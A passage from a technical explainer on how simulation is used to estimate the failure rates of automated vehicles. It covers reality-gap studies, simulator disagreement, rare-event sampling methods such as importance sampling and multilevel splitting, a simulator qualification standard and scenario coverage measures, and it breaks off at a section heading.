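The simulator overestimated failures in some cases and underestimated them in others, and for the end-to-end system it was wrong in every run on the two harder courses. To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the team bypassed its obstacle detection and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The car then completed all eight runs in reality as well as in simulation, so perception had caused the failures. The simulated car also turned left too tightly, in a circle of about 1 m radius compared with 1.8 m for the real car, but this didn't cause the failures.

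In the mixed-reality runs, a real car drove while software added virtual obstacles to its sensor data. These runs reproduced the real failure counts on every course, but the car has to drive in real time, which is too slow for the billions of runs that simulation makes possible.

The experiment consisted of a few dozen runs of a toy-sized car, and a robotaxi company that builds its simulator from its own fleet's recordings may get much more accurate results. The experiment shows that large outcome errors of both kinds happen, but not how common they are in commercial simulators.

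Published research offers little evidence about the gap between simulated and real failure rates. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. They distinguish false confidence, when a simulator is easier than real driving and hides failures, from false alarms, when engineers chase failures that exist only in simulation. Of the 235 studies, 132 compared simulation directly with reality, as Chandra Shekar and colleagues also did for the J-turn. But the studies mostly measured something other than failure. The most common subject was sensor data or perception, in 107 studies, while 34 reported a safety outcome such as collisions and only 8 reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. A simulated image can closely resemble a photograph and still differ in the detail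 that makes a neural network miss a pedestrian, so image quality is weak evidence about s(x) − r(x).

### Two simulators, one scenario

Comparing two simulators is much cheaper than comparing a simulator with a car. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simple simulator and a slow, detailed one. The simple simulators gave the driving software the true positions of obstacles and used basic equations of motion. The detailed ones modelled the physics closely and, in some tests, the sensors too. The outcomes matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other.

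Most of the matches behind those figures were scenarios that ended safely in both simulators. Both runs failed in only 1.7% of scenarios. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the outcomes would have matched about 78% and 67% of the time if each simulator had produced as many failures as it did, but with no relation to the other's. Across the whole set, the simple simulator therefore gave almost no indication of which scenarios would fail in the detailed one.

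Sorokin and colleagues write that missed failures were more common than false alarms, but their precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were more common. Either way, the simple simulator caught at most about a quarter of the failures. The two simulators differed most when another car cut in ahead. In six searches and 3,675 tests, the simple simulator found no failure that the detailed one confirmed, while 1,920 tests in the detailed simulator found 772. These searches targeted dangerous situations, so 772 out of 1,920 is not a failure rate for real driving.

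The team's own method trains a classifier to predict where the two simulators will agree and sends only the doubtful scenarios to the slow, detailed one. In the same computing time, it found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone. It also missed some failures. When the team reran a sample of emergency-braking tests that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% failed in the detailed one.

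More detail doesn't guarantee agreement either. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives the example of one lane-keeping system tested on the same road in three simulators. The car reached its destination in all three but failed the test in two. At least one of these outcomes must differ from what a real car would do on that road, and we can't tell which from the simulators alone.

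### The same run, repeated

Even in a single simulator, the same test may give different results on different runs. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* describes repeated runs of benchmark scenarios in two open-source simulators, with no change to the scenario or the driving software. In CARLA, 31.3% of the scenarios could pass on one run and fail on another, while none did in MetaDrive.

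Repeated runs of the same simulation can give different results, often for mundane reasons. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one simulation that was run 30 times with identical settings. The results varied even without simulated sensor noise. The simulator's programs ran in parallel, so small differences in computing time changed the order of events, and the numerical solver in the car's controller did not always return the same answer. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations and image rendering as causes.

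Chance variation between runs of the same scenario matters much less in random simulation than when testers judge a scenario on a single run. If they run each randomly drawn condition once, the ordinary sampling error already includes this variation. But a scenario that fails 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing a single run, and only about a 3% chance of passing ten in a row. If the outcome depends on how busy the computer is, then so does s(x), and the failure rate partly reflects the testers' hardware.

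A simulator can be perfectly repeatable and still be inaccurate. On the same course and with the same software, the simulated toy car completed all eight runs, while the real one failed at the bend in four of its eight.

### Measuring the gap in failure rates

Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that applies directly to the failure rate, which they call risk-estimation fidelity. Testers estimate the failure probability once from real runs and once from simulated runs, using the same statistical method for both. They choose a tolerance ε and a confidence level 1 − α, and the simulator qualifies if

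Pr(|simulated estimate − real estimate| < ε) > 1 − α.

Testers need a limited set of real scenarios, drawn from the operational profile, and a comparable set of simulated ones. If the simulator doesn't qualify, they first add simulated runs. If that doesn't help, they improve the simulator and start again. If it still doesn't qualify, they report the smallest ε for which it would. Once it qualifies, they can scale up the simulation, and they repeat the check as real driving data arrive.

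In the worked example, a "failure" is a near miss. The testers record 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two rates are within 2 percentage points of each other, but reach only 83%. Increasing the simulated runs to 4,000, with 102 near misses (2.55%), raises the confidence to 91%. They then improve the simulator, record 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%), and just meet the 95% target.

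Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the 500 road scenarios. If the simulated rate had stayed at 2.25%, even an unlimited number of simulated runs would have raised the confidence only from 83% to 85%. Reaching 95% would have taken about 1,230 road scenarios.

The tolerance also limits what the testers can claim afterwards. Zhao and colleagues scale up to 50,000 simulated runs and obtain a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with an interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. That interval applies to the simulator's rate, and with a tolerance of 2 points, the real rate could be as high as about 4.8%.

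The check can become uninformative when failures are rare, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If a car crashes once in a million scenarios, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crashes, and neither will 2,000 simulated ones. Both estimated rates are then zero, so the simulator passes however inaccurate it is. Requiring the two rates to agree within 10% of each other would avoid this, but it would take at least 100 real crashes, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Testers can use near misses instead, if they have reason to believe that a simulator that reproduces near misses accurately also reproduces crashes accurately.

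Two similar failure rates can also come from quite different failures. The end-to-end toy car failed 3 of 13 runs in reality and 5 of 13 in simulation. The simulator was wrong about all eight runs on the harder courses, but the totals alone could make it look only a little pessimistic. The measure also treats false alarms and missed hazards alike, and Zhao and colleagues want a version that penalises missed hazards more heavily. For now, the measure is better for rejecting a simulator than for approving one. They say that approval also needs evidence about the simulator's physical models and how carefully its makers built it.

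### An international standard for simulators

Regulators now have a common procedure for examining that sort of evidence. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506 on 7 October 2026. ISO (2026) describes it as a qualification scheme for virtual test environments, with criteria and procedures for assessing them. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less consensus than a full International Standard.

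According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, assessors look at how well the simulation environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. The scheme covers open-loop tests, in which the system's decisions don't affect what it sees next, and closed-loop tests, in which they do. According to ISO's summary, the draft covers set-ups made entirely of software and hybrids with real hardware or a whole vehicle. The scheme grew out of research funded by Transport Canada. In an earlier stage of that research, Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues checked their approach against physical tests on a Canadian government track (*Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification*).

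UN Regulation 185, one of the 2026 rules on automated driving, requires manufacturers to show that their test environments are credible. They can use a qualification to support an application under the regulation, but the qualification doesn't replace the regulation's own requirements.

The scheme does not evaluate the driving system or validate individual models within the simulator, such as those of sensors or vehicle dynamics. In the toy-car experiment, the problem was in simulated perception, so somebody still has to check the sensor models separately, although assessors might notice a bad one when they examine the environment's overall performance. The scheme's stated scope also leaves out the operational profile. A company could therefore use a qualified simulator and still publish a failure rate several times too low because it underestimated how often its cars meet glare.

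### Sifakis and the developers

Joseph Sifakis won the Turing Award in 2007 for work on model checking. In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A Conversation with Turing Award Winner Sifakis"; 肖, 2026), he dismissed American claims of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident as technically meaningless. He argued that simulated miles are meaningful only if the company links them to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

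Sifakis also argued more broadly that engineers testing any system need a theory of coverage, a way to show that their tests have included every kind of dangerous situation. He considers this theory mature for conventional software but missing for driverless cars, and without it he sees no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. Part of the difficulty is that engineers can verify each of a car's 15 or so kinds of manoeuvre separately, but must then verify the combinations, which is harder. Sifakis has a commercial interest as chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. The company is cross-checking simulations of passenger pick-up and drop-off against real vehicles.

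His point about the link to real driving is right, because neither profile error nor outcome error depends on the number of runs. The demand for a theory of coverage goes too far as a general rule. Testers can estimate a failure rate from real driving without listing the dangers, because unlisted dangers still turn up in their natural proportions. The demand is much more reasonable for simulation, where the car meets only the conditions that somebody built in.

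Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their review that simulation makes rare and hazardous situations repeatable, costs less, and lets testers run many tests at once, whereas testing on public roads exposes other people to the failures testers hope to find. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026) makes a similar case for simulating driver-assistance features. It compares simulated results with physical ones, with the aim of moving approval tests entirely into simulation. Daniel Quirke of the developer Wayve, which contributed to the ISO document, told Highways News that simulation is "at the core of any credible safety case".

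Simulation may also be more reliable for comparing two releases than for measuring the failure rate of either. If the simulator is wrong about both in the same way, much of the error cancels when testers subtract one rate from the other. But the errors can differ between systems. In the toy-car experiment, the modular system did better at the bend in simulation, but the end-to-end system did better there in reality. Those two systems used different sensors, however, and successive versions of one company's software are probably more alike. A company with several years of releases could check whether the versions that did better in its simulator also did better on the road.

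## Can simulation be steered towards rare failures without biasing the estimate?

Plain random simulation takes about 100 million runs to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate with a relative error of 10%. Testers can use far fewer if they steer the runs towards dangerous conditions and then correct the failure count for that steering. The corrected estimate is right on average, but the result of a single test campaign can be far off if the testers steered towards the wrong conditions.

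### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw conditions from a proposal q(x), a distribution they have chosen because it should produce many failures, instead of from the operational profile p(x). Let 1_F(x) equal 1 if the system fails in condition x and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

P(fail) = ∫ 1_F(x) p(x) dx = ∫ 1_F(x) [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx

But the last expression is an average over conditions drawn from q, so testers can run N conditions from q, weight each failure by p(x)/q(x), and divide the sum of the weights by N. If q makes a condition a hundred times as common as p does, a failure there counts as a hundredth of a failure.

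This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test equals P(fail), as long as q(x) is above zero wherever the system could fail (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*).

System A from the pedestrian example fails at 12 to 13 m/s when the pedestrian appears 20 to 22 m ahead, which is 0.364% of the space. Suppose an engineer suspects trouble nearby, and the testers draw every run from a box of 11 to 14 m/s and 18 to 24 m. The box covers 18/550 of the space, so each failure is weighted by that fraction, 0.0327. One run in nine fails, so a thousand runs should produce about 111 failures and an estimate of 111 × 0.0327 / 1,000, or 0.363%. The relative standard error is 9%, compared with 52% for a thousand runs of plain random simulation. For an error of 10%, the testers need 800 runs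 instead of about 27,500.

The best possible proposal would remove the error altogether. Error arises because some runs contribute nothing and others contribute unequal weights, so the ideal is a proposal under which every run fails and every weight is the same:

q*(x) = p(x)/P(fail) inside F, and 0 outside

The ideal proposal distribution is the operational profile restricted to the failure region. Every weight then equals P(fail), and one run gives the exact answer. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that nobody can use this distribution, because its formula contains P(fail), which is what testers want to find. It still shows that a good proposal should produce failures in their natural proportions. A proposal that concentrates on the most spectacular crashes will collect many failures with tiny weights,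 and occasionally an ordinary one with an enormous weight that distorts the estimate.

### The cross-entropy method

Testers rarely have an engineer who can specify the right region to sample. The cross-entropy method builds a proposal distribution by trial and error, using a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the shortest time to collision.

1. Testers choose a family of distributions with adjustable settings, such as bell curves with a movable centre, and start near the operational profile.
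2. They run a batch of simulations from the current proposal and rank them by closeness to failure.
3. They keep the worst few per cent, whether or not those runs failed.
4. They refit the family to the runs they kept, weighting each by p(x)/q(x) so that the fit stays tied to real use. The refit minimises cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch between two distributions.
5. They repeat this until the worst runs are all failures, then draw a fresh batch from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

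O'Kelly and colleagues used steered simulation to test neural-network drivers on a simulated stretch of Interstate 80 in California, with five other cars. The simulation had about 500 parameters, 404 of which controlled how the other drivers behaved. The final sampling distribution favoured scenarios in which other cars boxed in the test car and the cars behind it drove about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation, but the gain in precision was sometimes small. For one of the rarest events, 100,000 steered runs gave an estimate of 19.8 ± 8.9 per million, compared with 20 ± 14.1 from the same number of plain runs.

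### One in a million in six stages

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, divides a rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. Suppose testers want to measure a failure probability that is in fact one in a million:

1. They run 1,000 simulations from the operational profile and find the level of danger that only the worst 100 reach.
2. They discard the other 900 and make small random changes to the surviving 100 until they have 1,000 runs again. They reject any change that takes a run back below the level, and they accept the rest in a way that keeps the conditions in their natural proportions.
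3. They rank the new runs, raise the level so that the worst 100 again survive, and repeat.
4. At the sixth level, the worst 100 runs are failures.

Each stage estimates the chance of reaching the next level, given that a run has reached the current one. The failure probability is the product:

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

This takes about 6,000 runs. The same number of plain runs would have a 0.6% chance of producing at least one failure. If the runs within each stage were independent, each fraction would have a relative error of √(0.9/100), or 9.5%, and the product would have an error of √6 × 9.5%, or 23%. Plain simulation needs about 18.5 million runs to reach the same error. The advantage grows as failures become rarer, since a failure probability of one in a billion takes nine stages and only 2.25 times as many runs for the same error.

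In practice the error is larger, because the 1,000 runs at each stage are generated from 100 survivors and resemble them. The method also relies on the danger measure to guide the runs towards failure. If the runs that would eventually have reached some part of F score low on that measure at the second stage, the testers discard them, and the product omits that part's probability.

### Adaptive stress testing

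Sometimes engineers first want to know how a system is most likely to fail. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe, searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. It treats the search as a game for a reinforcement learning program, which improves its choices by trial and reward. At each moment of a simulation, the program chooses the disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pilot's turn. Its reward has three parts:

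- the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose
- a bonus for bringing the system closer to failure
- a large bonus if the system fails.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program scores highest when it finds the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. This matters because some failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve at the last moment, and an engineer learns little from a simulation that finds this.

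Lee and colleagues used the method on ACAS X, then under development as the successor to TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied prototypes. The team searched for the most likely near mid-air collisions in encounters between two and three aircraft, using a tree search that needed access only to the simulator's random number generator. They also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side to find encounters in which only ACAS X failed, and reported the results to the ACAS X developers.

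The search doesn't produce a failure rate. The program chooses disturbances to earn rewards, so the share of its runs that fail reflects how well it has learned. The likelihood of the path it finds doesn't give the failure rate either. Two systems can have the same most likely failure, but if one also fails in a thousand slightly different ways, its failure probability may be far higher. To get a rate, testers have to know how much of F surrounds the failure they found and whether F has other parts elsewhere.

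### Larger speed-ups from learned samplers

Feng and colleagues reported much larger gains than O'Kelly's team. In their simulated traffic, other vehicles behave naturally nearly all the time, but at selected moments a neural network may make one perform a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The weight of a run is the product of one ratio per time step. The ratio is 1 whenever the traffic behaves naturally, so the weights stay manageable even on a long drive. The team trained the network only on the critical moments, which were fewer than 1% of time steps. Michigan Engineering (2023) credits this with making the testing much cheaper.

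On a 400 m stretch of two-lane highway, the test car crashed in 0.158 runs per million in natural traffic and in about 3,210 per million in the altered traffic. To get a 90% interval of ±30%, plain simulation needed 190 million runs and the steered version an average of 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The saving is smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the weights vary, so each weighted crash adds less precision to the estimate. The steered version therefore needed about 290 crashes, compared with about 30 in plain simulation.

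The team then drove a real Lincoln among virtual cars on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. They calculate that each track would have required more than 20 million tests with natural traffic. The 156 and 117 tests do not include the simulation used to train the network.

In a check for bias, the steered results agreed with the crash rate from 234 million natural runs in the simulator. However, those natural runs contain only about 37 crashes, so the comparison has a margin of error of about 27%. It would detect steering that missed half the crashes, but probably not steering that missed a tenth.

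Long sequences of disturbances are difficult for importance sampling in general, because small errors in the proposal distribution multiply across disturbances. Suppose the ideal proposal is a bell curve for each disturbance, and the testers' proposal is off by a tenth of a standard deviation for each one. Reaching a relative error of 10% then takes about 170 runs with 100 disturbances and 16 million with 1,200.

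In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), Lipkis and Agogino at NASA avoided the weights. They start from the likeliest failure that adaptive stress testing finds and make small random changes to it, keeping only changes that still lead to failure and favouring the more probable ones. Given enough time, this yields failures in their natural proportions. These samples alone don't show how rare failures are, so they also sample from a series of distributions that shift gradually from ordinary operation to failures only, and add up the changes between them to estimate the probability of failure.

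Lipkis and Agogino test the method on a drone whose altitude drifts randomly for five seconds and which fails if it drops more than 15 m. The exact failure probability is 9.9 in a trillion. With about 10 million runs, the method estimated 8.6 in a trillion, with a 95% interval from roughly a third of the estimate to three times it. Plain simulation would need about 100 billion runs, on average, to produce one failure. The result is very good for so rare an event, but this drone has a single, obvious way to fail. In their other example, a coding error leaves a hovering drone without correction along four diagonal corridors. The sampler produced many failures in that case, but they report no failure probability to check.

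Learning programs often settle on one way to fail. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, measured this on a simulated lunar lander that misses its pad about once in 1.8 million landings. They first ran two billion plain simulations, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core, to collect genuine failures for comparison. They then gave three methods 100,000 simulations each:

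| Method | Share of its runs that failed | Share of the known failures it came close to |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Cross-entropy, two bell curves | 0% | none |
| Diffusion model | 67% | 88% |

The diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images, learned to produce disturbances that make the lander drift either left or right. Adaptive stress testing had the highest failure rate but came close to few of the known failures, so a tester who compared only failure rates would have picked the wrong method. Delecki and colleagues use their sampler to describe failures, not to estimate P(fail).

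### When the proposal misses a region

If a proposal neglects part of F, the estimate will usually be too low, and the results may not reveal the error. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* for a system with one disturbance, X, which follows a standard normal distribution. The system fails if X is very high or very low, but the testers know only about the failures at high X and centre their proposal there.

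Suppose a system fails when a standard normal variable is above 4 or below −3.5. The probability is 32 per million on the high side and 233 per million on the low side, so P(fail) is about 264 per million. Ten thousand runs with a proposal distribution centred on 4 will almost certainly give an estimate close to 32 per million, with an apparent relative error of 2%, even though the true probability is more than eight times as high.

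The estimate is still technically unbiased, because the proposal reaches the low side about once in 30 trillion runs and a failure there has a weight of at least 3.6 billion, which restores the average. But no tester will ever see that run, so more runs only make the wrong answer look more precise. Ten thousand plain runs would have had a 90% chance of hitting the low side at least once.

The same thing happened in experiments. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested several methods on a two-dimensional problem where F has two separate peaks of likelihood. The cross-entropy method with a single bell curve found only one peak, and its estimates were about 50% too low, though their apparent error was usually under 5%. Estimates from multilevel splitting were 30 to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two bell curves did well, but testers of a real system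 don't know how many curves they need. In Feng and colleagues' work, a variant that trained on data from its own evolving policy also underestimated the crash rate.

O'Kelly and colleagues' results may show a milder case. They compared steered and plain estimates at eight danger thresholds, four for each of two driving programs. At seven of the eight, the steered estimate was lower than the estimate from that program's largest plain sample, twice by about 2.5 standard errors. The thresholds overlap, so this is much weaker evidence than eight separate experiments, but a proposal that undersamples part of F would be expected to produce this pattern.

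An obvious precaution is to draw some runs from the operational profile, which statisticians call a defensive mixture. Suppose System A has a second failing rectangle, the same size as the first, at low speed and short range. Its failure probability is then 0.727%, but the engineer's box still contains only the original rectangle. With 1,000 runs, the testers face this choice:

| Share of runs from the box | Relative error for the known rectangle | Chance of missing the other one | Weight of a failure outside the box |
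|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9% | 100% | none occur |
| 90% | 9% | 70% | 10 |
| 50% | 13% | 16% | 2 |
| 0% (plain simulation) | 52% | 3% | 1 |

With 90% of the runs in the box, seven campaigns in ten will give an estimate of about 0.36%, half the true rate, with a small apparent error. In most of the others, a single failure outside the box, with a weight of 10, raises the estimate to about 1.36%, nearly double the true rate. The estimates average out to the true rate, but hardly any campaign comes close to it. An even split looks much better here, since it makes the known rectangle only slightly harder to measure.

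### What a guaranteed bound costs

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the defensive mixture to calculate an upper limit on P(fail) that holds at a stated confidence for a finite number of runs. If a share α of the runs comes from the steered distribution and the rest from the operational profile, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which makes this limit possible. They find the likely failure region with a surrogate model, as Moss and colleagues do in Bayesian safety validation.

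One test simulated a car that follows another and can brake at only 3 m/s², using starting conditions that would be safe if it could brake at 8 m/s². The true failure probability was 0.845%, and the new upper limit approached this value faster than the standard one. For a simulated quadrotor with a failure probability of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation. Both limits were close to the true value, and failures this common are not hard to measure.

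For really rare failures, the formula is less helpful. It includes a term that doesn't shrink however good the proposal is:

7 ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)(1 − α)], where 1 − β is the confidence level

At 95% confidence, this keeps the limit above about 8.6/N. Certifying a rate below one in a million would therefore take at least 8.6 million runs, compared with three million failure-free runs under the rule of three. A sharper formula might lower the constant but probably couldn't remove the problem, because a failure region that nobody has found can show up only in the runs drawn from the operational profile, which are plain random simulation. Steering lets testers measure known failures with fewer runs, but it does little to rule out unknown ones.

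DNV, the assurance company that took part in the work, describes the method in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. It says the guarantee also depends on the simulator and the operational profile, as any simulated failure rate does.

### Enclosing the failure region

To certify very low rates with few runs, testers have to assume something about the shape of F. Arief and colleagues assume that if the system fails in some condition, it also fails in every more extreme one. A single passing run then implies that the system passes in every milder condition. For example, a car that copes when the vehicle ahead brakes hard at a short distance would also cope with gentler braking at a longer one.

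Arief and colleagues use this to get an upper bound in four steps:

1. They collect passing and failing runs by any method, even one that misses part of F.
2. They train a neural network to separate the two, and shift its dividing line until everything on the "safe" side has been cleared by a passing run. The other side then contains all of F, along with some conditions that are actually safe.
3. They search this enclosure for every local peak of likelihood and centre part of the proposal on each one.
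4. They estimate the probability of the whole enclosure by importance sampling. Since F lies inside it, P(fail) can't be higher, apart from sampling error.

The bound held throughout the two-dimensional experiment, for probabilities as low as 4 in 10²⁴, even though the first step used runs from the single bell curve that had missed a peak. A poor classifier makes the enclosure too big, so the bound overestimates the failure probability. For a simulated car-following test with 15 random changes in the lead car's acceleration, Arief and colleagues calculate that checking whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million would take 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation.

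All of this depends on the assumption about danger, and Arief and colleagues say they have no guarantee without it. The assumption seems reasonable for braking distances, where physics sets the limit, but software faults need not follow it. System A fails at 12.5 m/s with the pedestrian 21 m ahead, but passes at 14 m/s with the pedestrian at 19 m, which is more dangerous on both counts. That one passing run would mark A's entire failure region as safe, and the upper bound would leave out every failure the system has. Testers could check the area marked safe with some random runs, but there is about a 70% chance that a hundred runs spread over the whole space would all miss A's failure region.

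## What does passing a catalogue of scenarios show?

Steered simulation is still meant to estimate a failure rate. In scenario-based testing, engineers usually ask the simpler question of whether the car copes when, for example, the vehicle ahead brakes hard or a pedestrian steps out. They work through a list of such situations and record a pass or a fail for each. A fail is easy to interpret, but a pass shows only that the car coped at the particular speeds and distances tested. Engineers also can't tell from the list how often each situation arises or which situations are missing.

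### From a sentence to a test

Logical and concrete scenarios are the last two of four levels of detail that Zhao and colleagues describe. For a car that cuts in from the next lane, the levels might look like this:

1. A functional scenario is a sentence in ordinary language: "a car in the next lane cuts in ahead".
2. An abstract scenario puts that sentence into a form a computer can read, with defined terms for the lanes, the cars and the manoeuvre.
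3. The logical scenario might have a closing speed of 10 to 60 km/h and a time to collision of 0.3 to 4 seconds. (Time to collision is how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed.)
4. One concrete scenario is then 40 km/h and 1.5 seconds.

Testers also need to know what counts as a pass. For cut-ins, the European Commission sets a threshold that depends on the closing speed v. A fully automated vehicle must avoid the collision if the time to collision, when the other vehicle is 30 cm into its lane, is above

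v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here β is the braking deceleration expected under the rules (6 m/s²), ρ is the time the car takes to start braking (0.1 s), and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 s). At 40 km/h the threshold is 1.18 seconds, so the car has to avoid a crash in the concrete scenario above. If the other car cuts in at 0.9 seconds, a crash doesn't break this rule.

The same threshold applies to pedestrians who step into the road, provided they were visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. System A, from the earlier pedestrian example, fails at 12.5 m/s with the pedestrian 21 m ahead. That leaves 1.68 seconds before impact, which is above the threshold of 1.29 seconds, so A breaks the rule. An inspector would discover the violation only by choosing a test inside A's small failing rectangle.

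### Where the scenarios come from

Crash records show which situations have killed people, but they mostly describe human drivers, and an automated car may have trouble in situations that people handle easily. Recorded driving data show what ordinary traffic looks like and, unlike a list of crashes, can show how often each situation occurs.

Hazard analysis starts from what could go wrong. In system-theoretic process analysis, for example, engineers list unsafe control actions, such as braking too late or not at all, and work back to their causes. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses this method to list malfunctions, then links each test scenario to the malfunctions it could reveal, so an auditor can trace the reason for each test.

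Regulations give a minimum list of scenarios and sometimes a procedure for extending it. Under the European rules, a manufacturer lists the objects a car may meet and what each might do. The rules' example includes ten events for other vehicles, three for pedestrians and six for cyclists, along with animals, debris and stray shopping carts. The manufacturer matches each event with a suitable response and combines the events with roads and weather. It must support its parameter ranges with evidence such as driving data or crash research. For critical scenarios, the rules advise against using only values found in databases, since the worst case may not have happened yet.

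### Ten billion combinations

A cut-in also depends on the road's curvature and grip, the rain, the light and the size of the other vehicle. Ten parameters with ten levels each give ten billion concrete scenarios. At ten seconds per run, one computer would need about 3,200 years to run them all.

Even that grid is too coarse to detect System A's failures, which occur when the pedestrian's distance is between 20 and 22 m. Ten evenly spaced distances include 18.75 m and 24.25 m but nothing between them, so System A would pass all ten billion runs.

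Pairwise selection is a common way to cut the number of runs. Testers choose runs so that, for any two parameters, every combination of their levels appears at least once. Any two parameters have 100 combinations, so this takes at least 100 runs. A simple construction comes close to that:

1. Pretend that each parameter has 11 levels, numbered 0 to 10, and number the parameters m = 0 to 9.
2. For every i and j from 0 to 10, create a run in which parameter m has level i + m × j, keeping only the remainder after division by 11.
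3. Wherever the imaginary eleventh level appears, replace it with any real one.

Because 11 is prime, the levels of any two parameters determine i and j. Before the replacement, each pair of levels therefore appears in exactly one of the 11² = 121 runs.

The saving rests on the assumption that no failure needs more than two parameters to take particular values. Suppose a car fails only when fog, a sharp bend and a white lorry coincide. Those three parameters have 1,000 combinations, and 121 runs can include at most 121 of them, so the chance of testing the bad one is about 12%. Testers can extend the construction to larger combinations, at a price:

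| Parameters that must combine to cause a failure | Runs that guarantee a test of it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 121 |
| 3 | 1,331 |
| 4 | 14,641 |
| 10 | 10 billion |

In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo studied failure reports from several kinds of conventional software and found that most failures were triggered by only one or two parameters, and none by more than six. This is encouraging, but many software settings have discrete values, such as on and off. Speed and distance are continuous, so testers have to choose which values to test and can miss a failure that lies between them.

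With 29 levels per parameter, neighbouring distances are 1.9 m apart, and 29², or 841, pairwise runs are certain to catch System A. Random simulation has a 95% chance of catching it in about the same number of runs, 823. Pairwise selection is certain to work only if the testers are right that two parameters matter and that the failure region is at least 1 m/s by 2 m, whereas random simulation needs neither assumption.

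### What coverage measures count

Testers can't run everything, so they report how much of some list they have reached. The main measures use different lists:

| Coverage of | What testers count | What 100% can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating environment | Listed conditions, such as rain or a roundabout, that appear in some test | Combinations of conditions |
| Scenario types | Logical scenarios with at least one concrete test | The rest of each parameter range |
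| Parameter combinations | Pairs or triples of levels that appear in some run | Values between levels, and larger combinations |
| Driving competencies | Manoeuvres the car has had to perform, such as merging | The same manoeuvre in other conditions |
| Road rules | Traffic rules that have applied in some test | Dangers that no rule mentions |
| Neurons | Units of a neural network that the tests have activated | Unsafe behaviour by the whole car |

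In April 2026 the European Commission proposed UN guidance that would assess coverage by environment, competency, scenario type and road rules together. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that none of these can robustly document coverage alone, according to *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that neuron coverage and input diversity give limited evidence about the safety of a whole system.

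A coverage figure also depends on how finely testers divide the parameters, a choice Zhao and colleagues call arbitrary. Testers who have tried ten distances have covered 100% of a plan with ten levels, but 36% of a plan with 28. This is part of what Sifakis meant when he told 肖 that driverless cars still lack a theory of coverage.

Covering a class of scenarios can require just one run, and one pass is very little evidence. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, it shows with 95% confidence only that the car fails in less than 95% of that class. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers* gives a formula for the number of tests that would measure the success rate in each class to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ:

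n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of one percentage point at 95% confidence in a single class, n is about 18,400. To have 95% confidence in 100 classes at once, testers can divide δ by 100, which raises n to about 41,500 per class and the total to 4.1 million. Testers who only want an upper limit need fewer runs if the car never fails. 300 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in that class is below 1%. Even 300 is far more than the single run per class that full coverage may require.

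### From a catalogue to a failure probability

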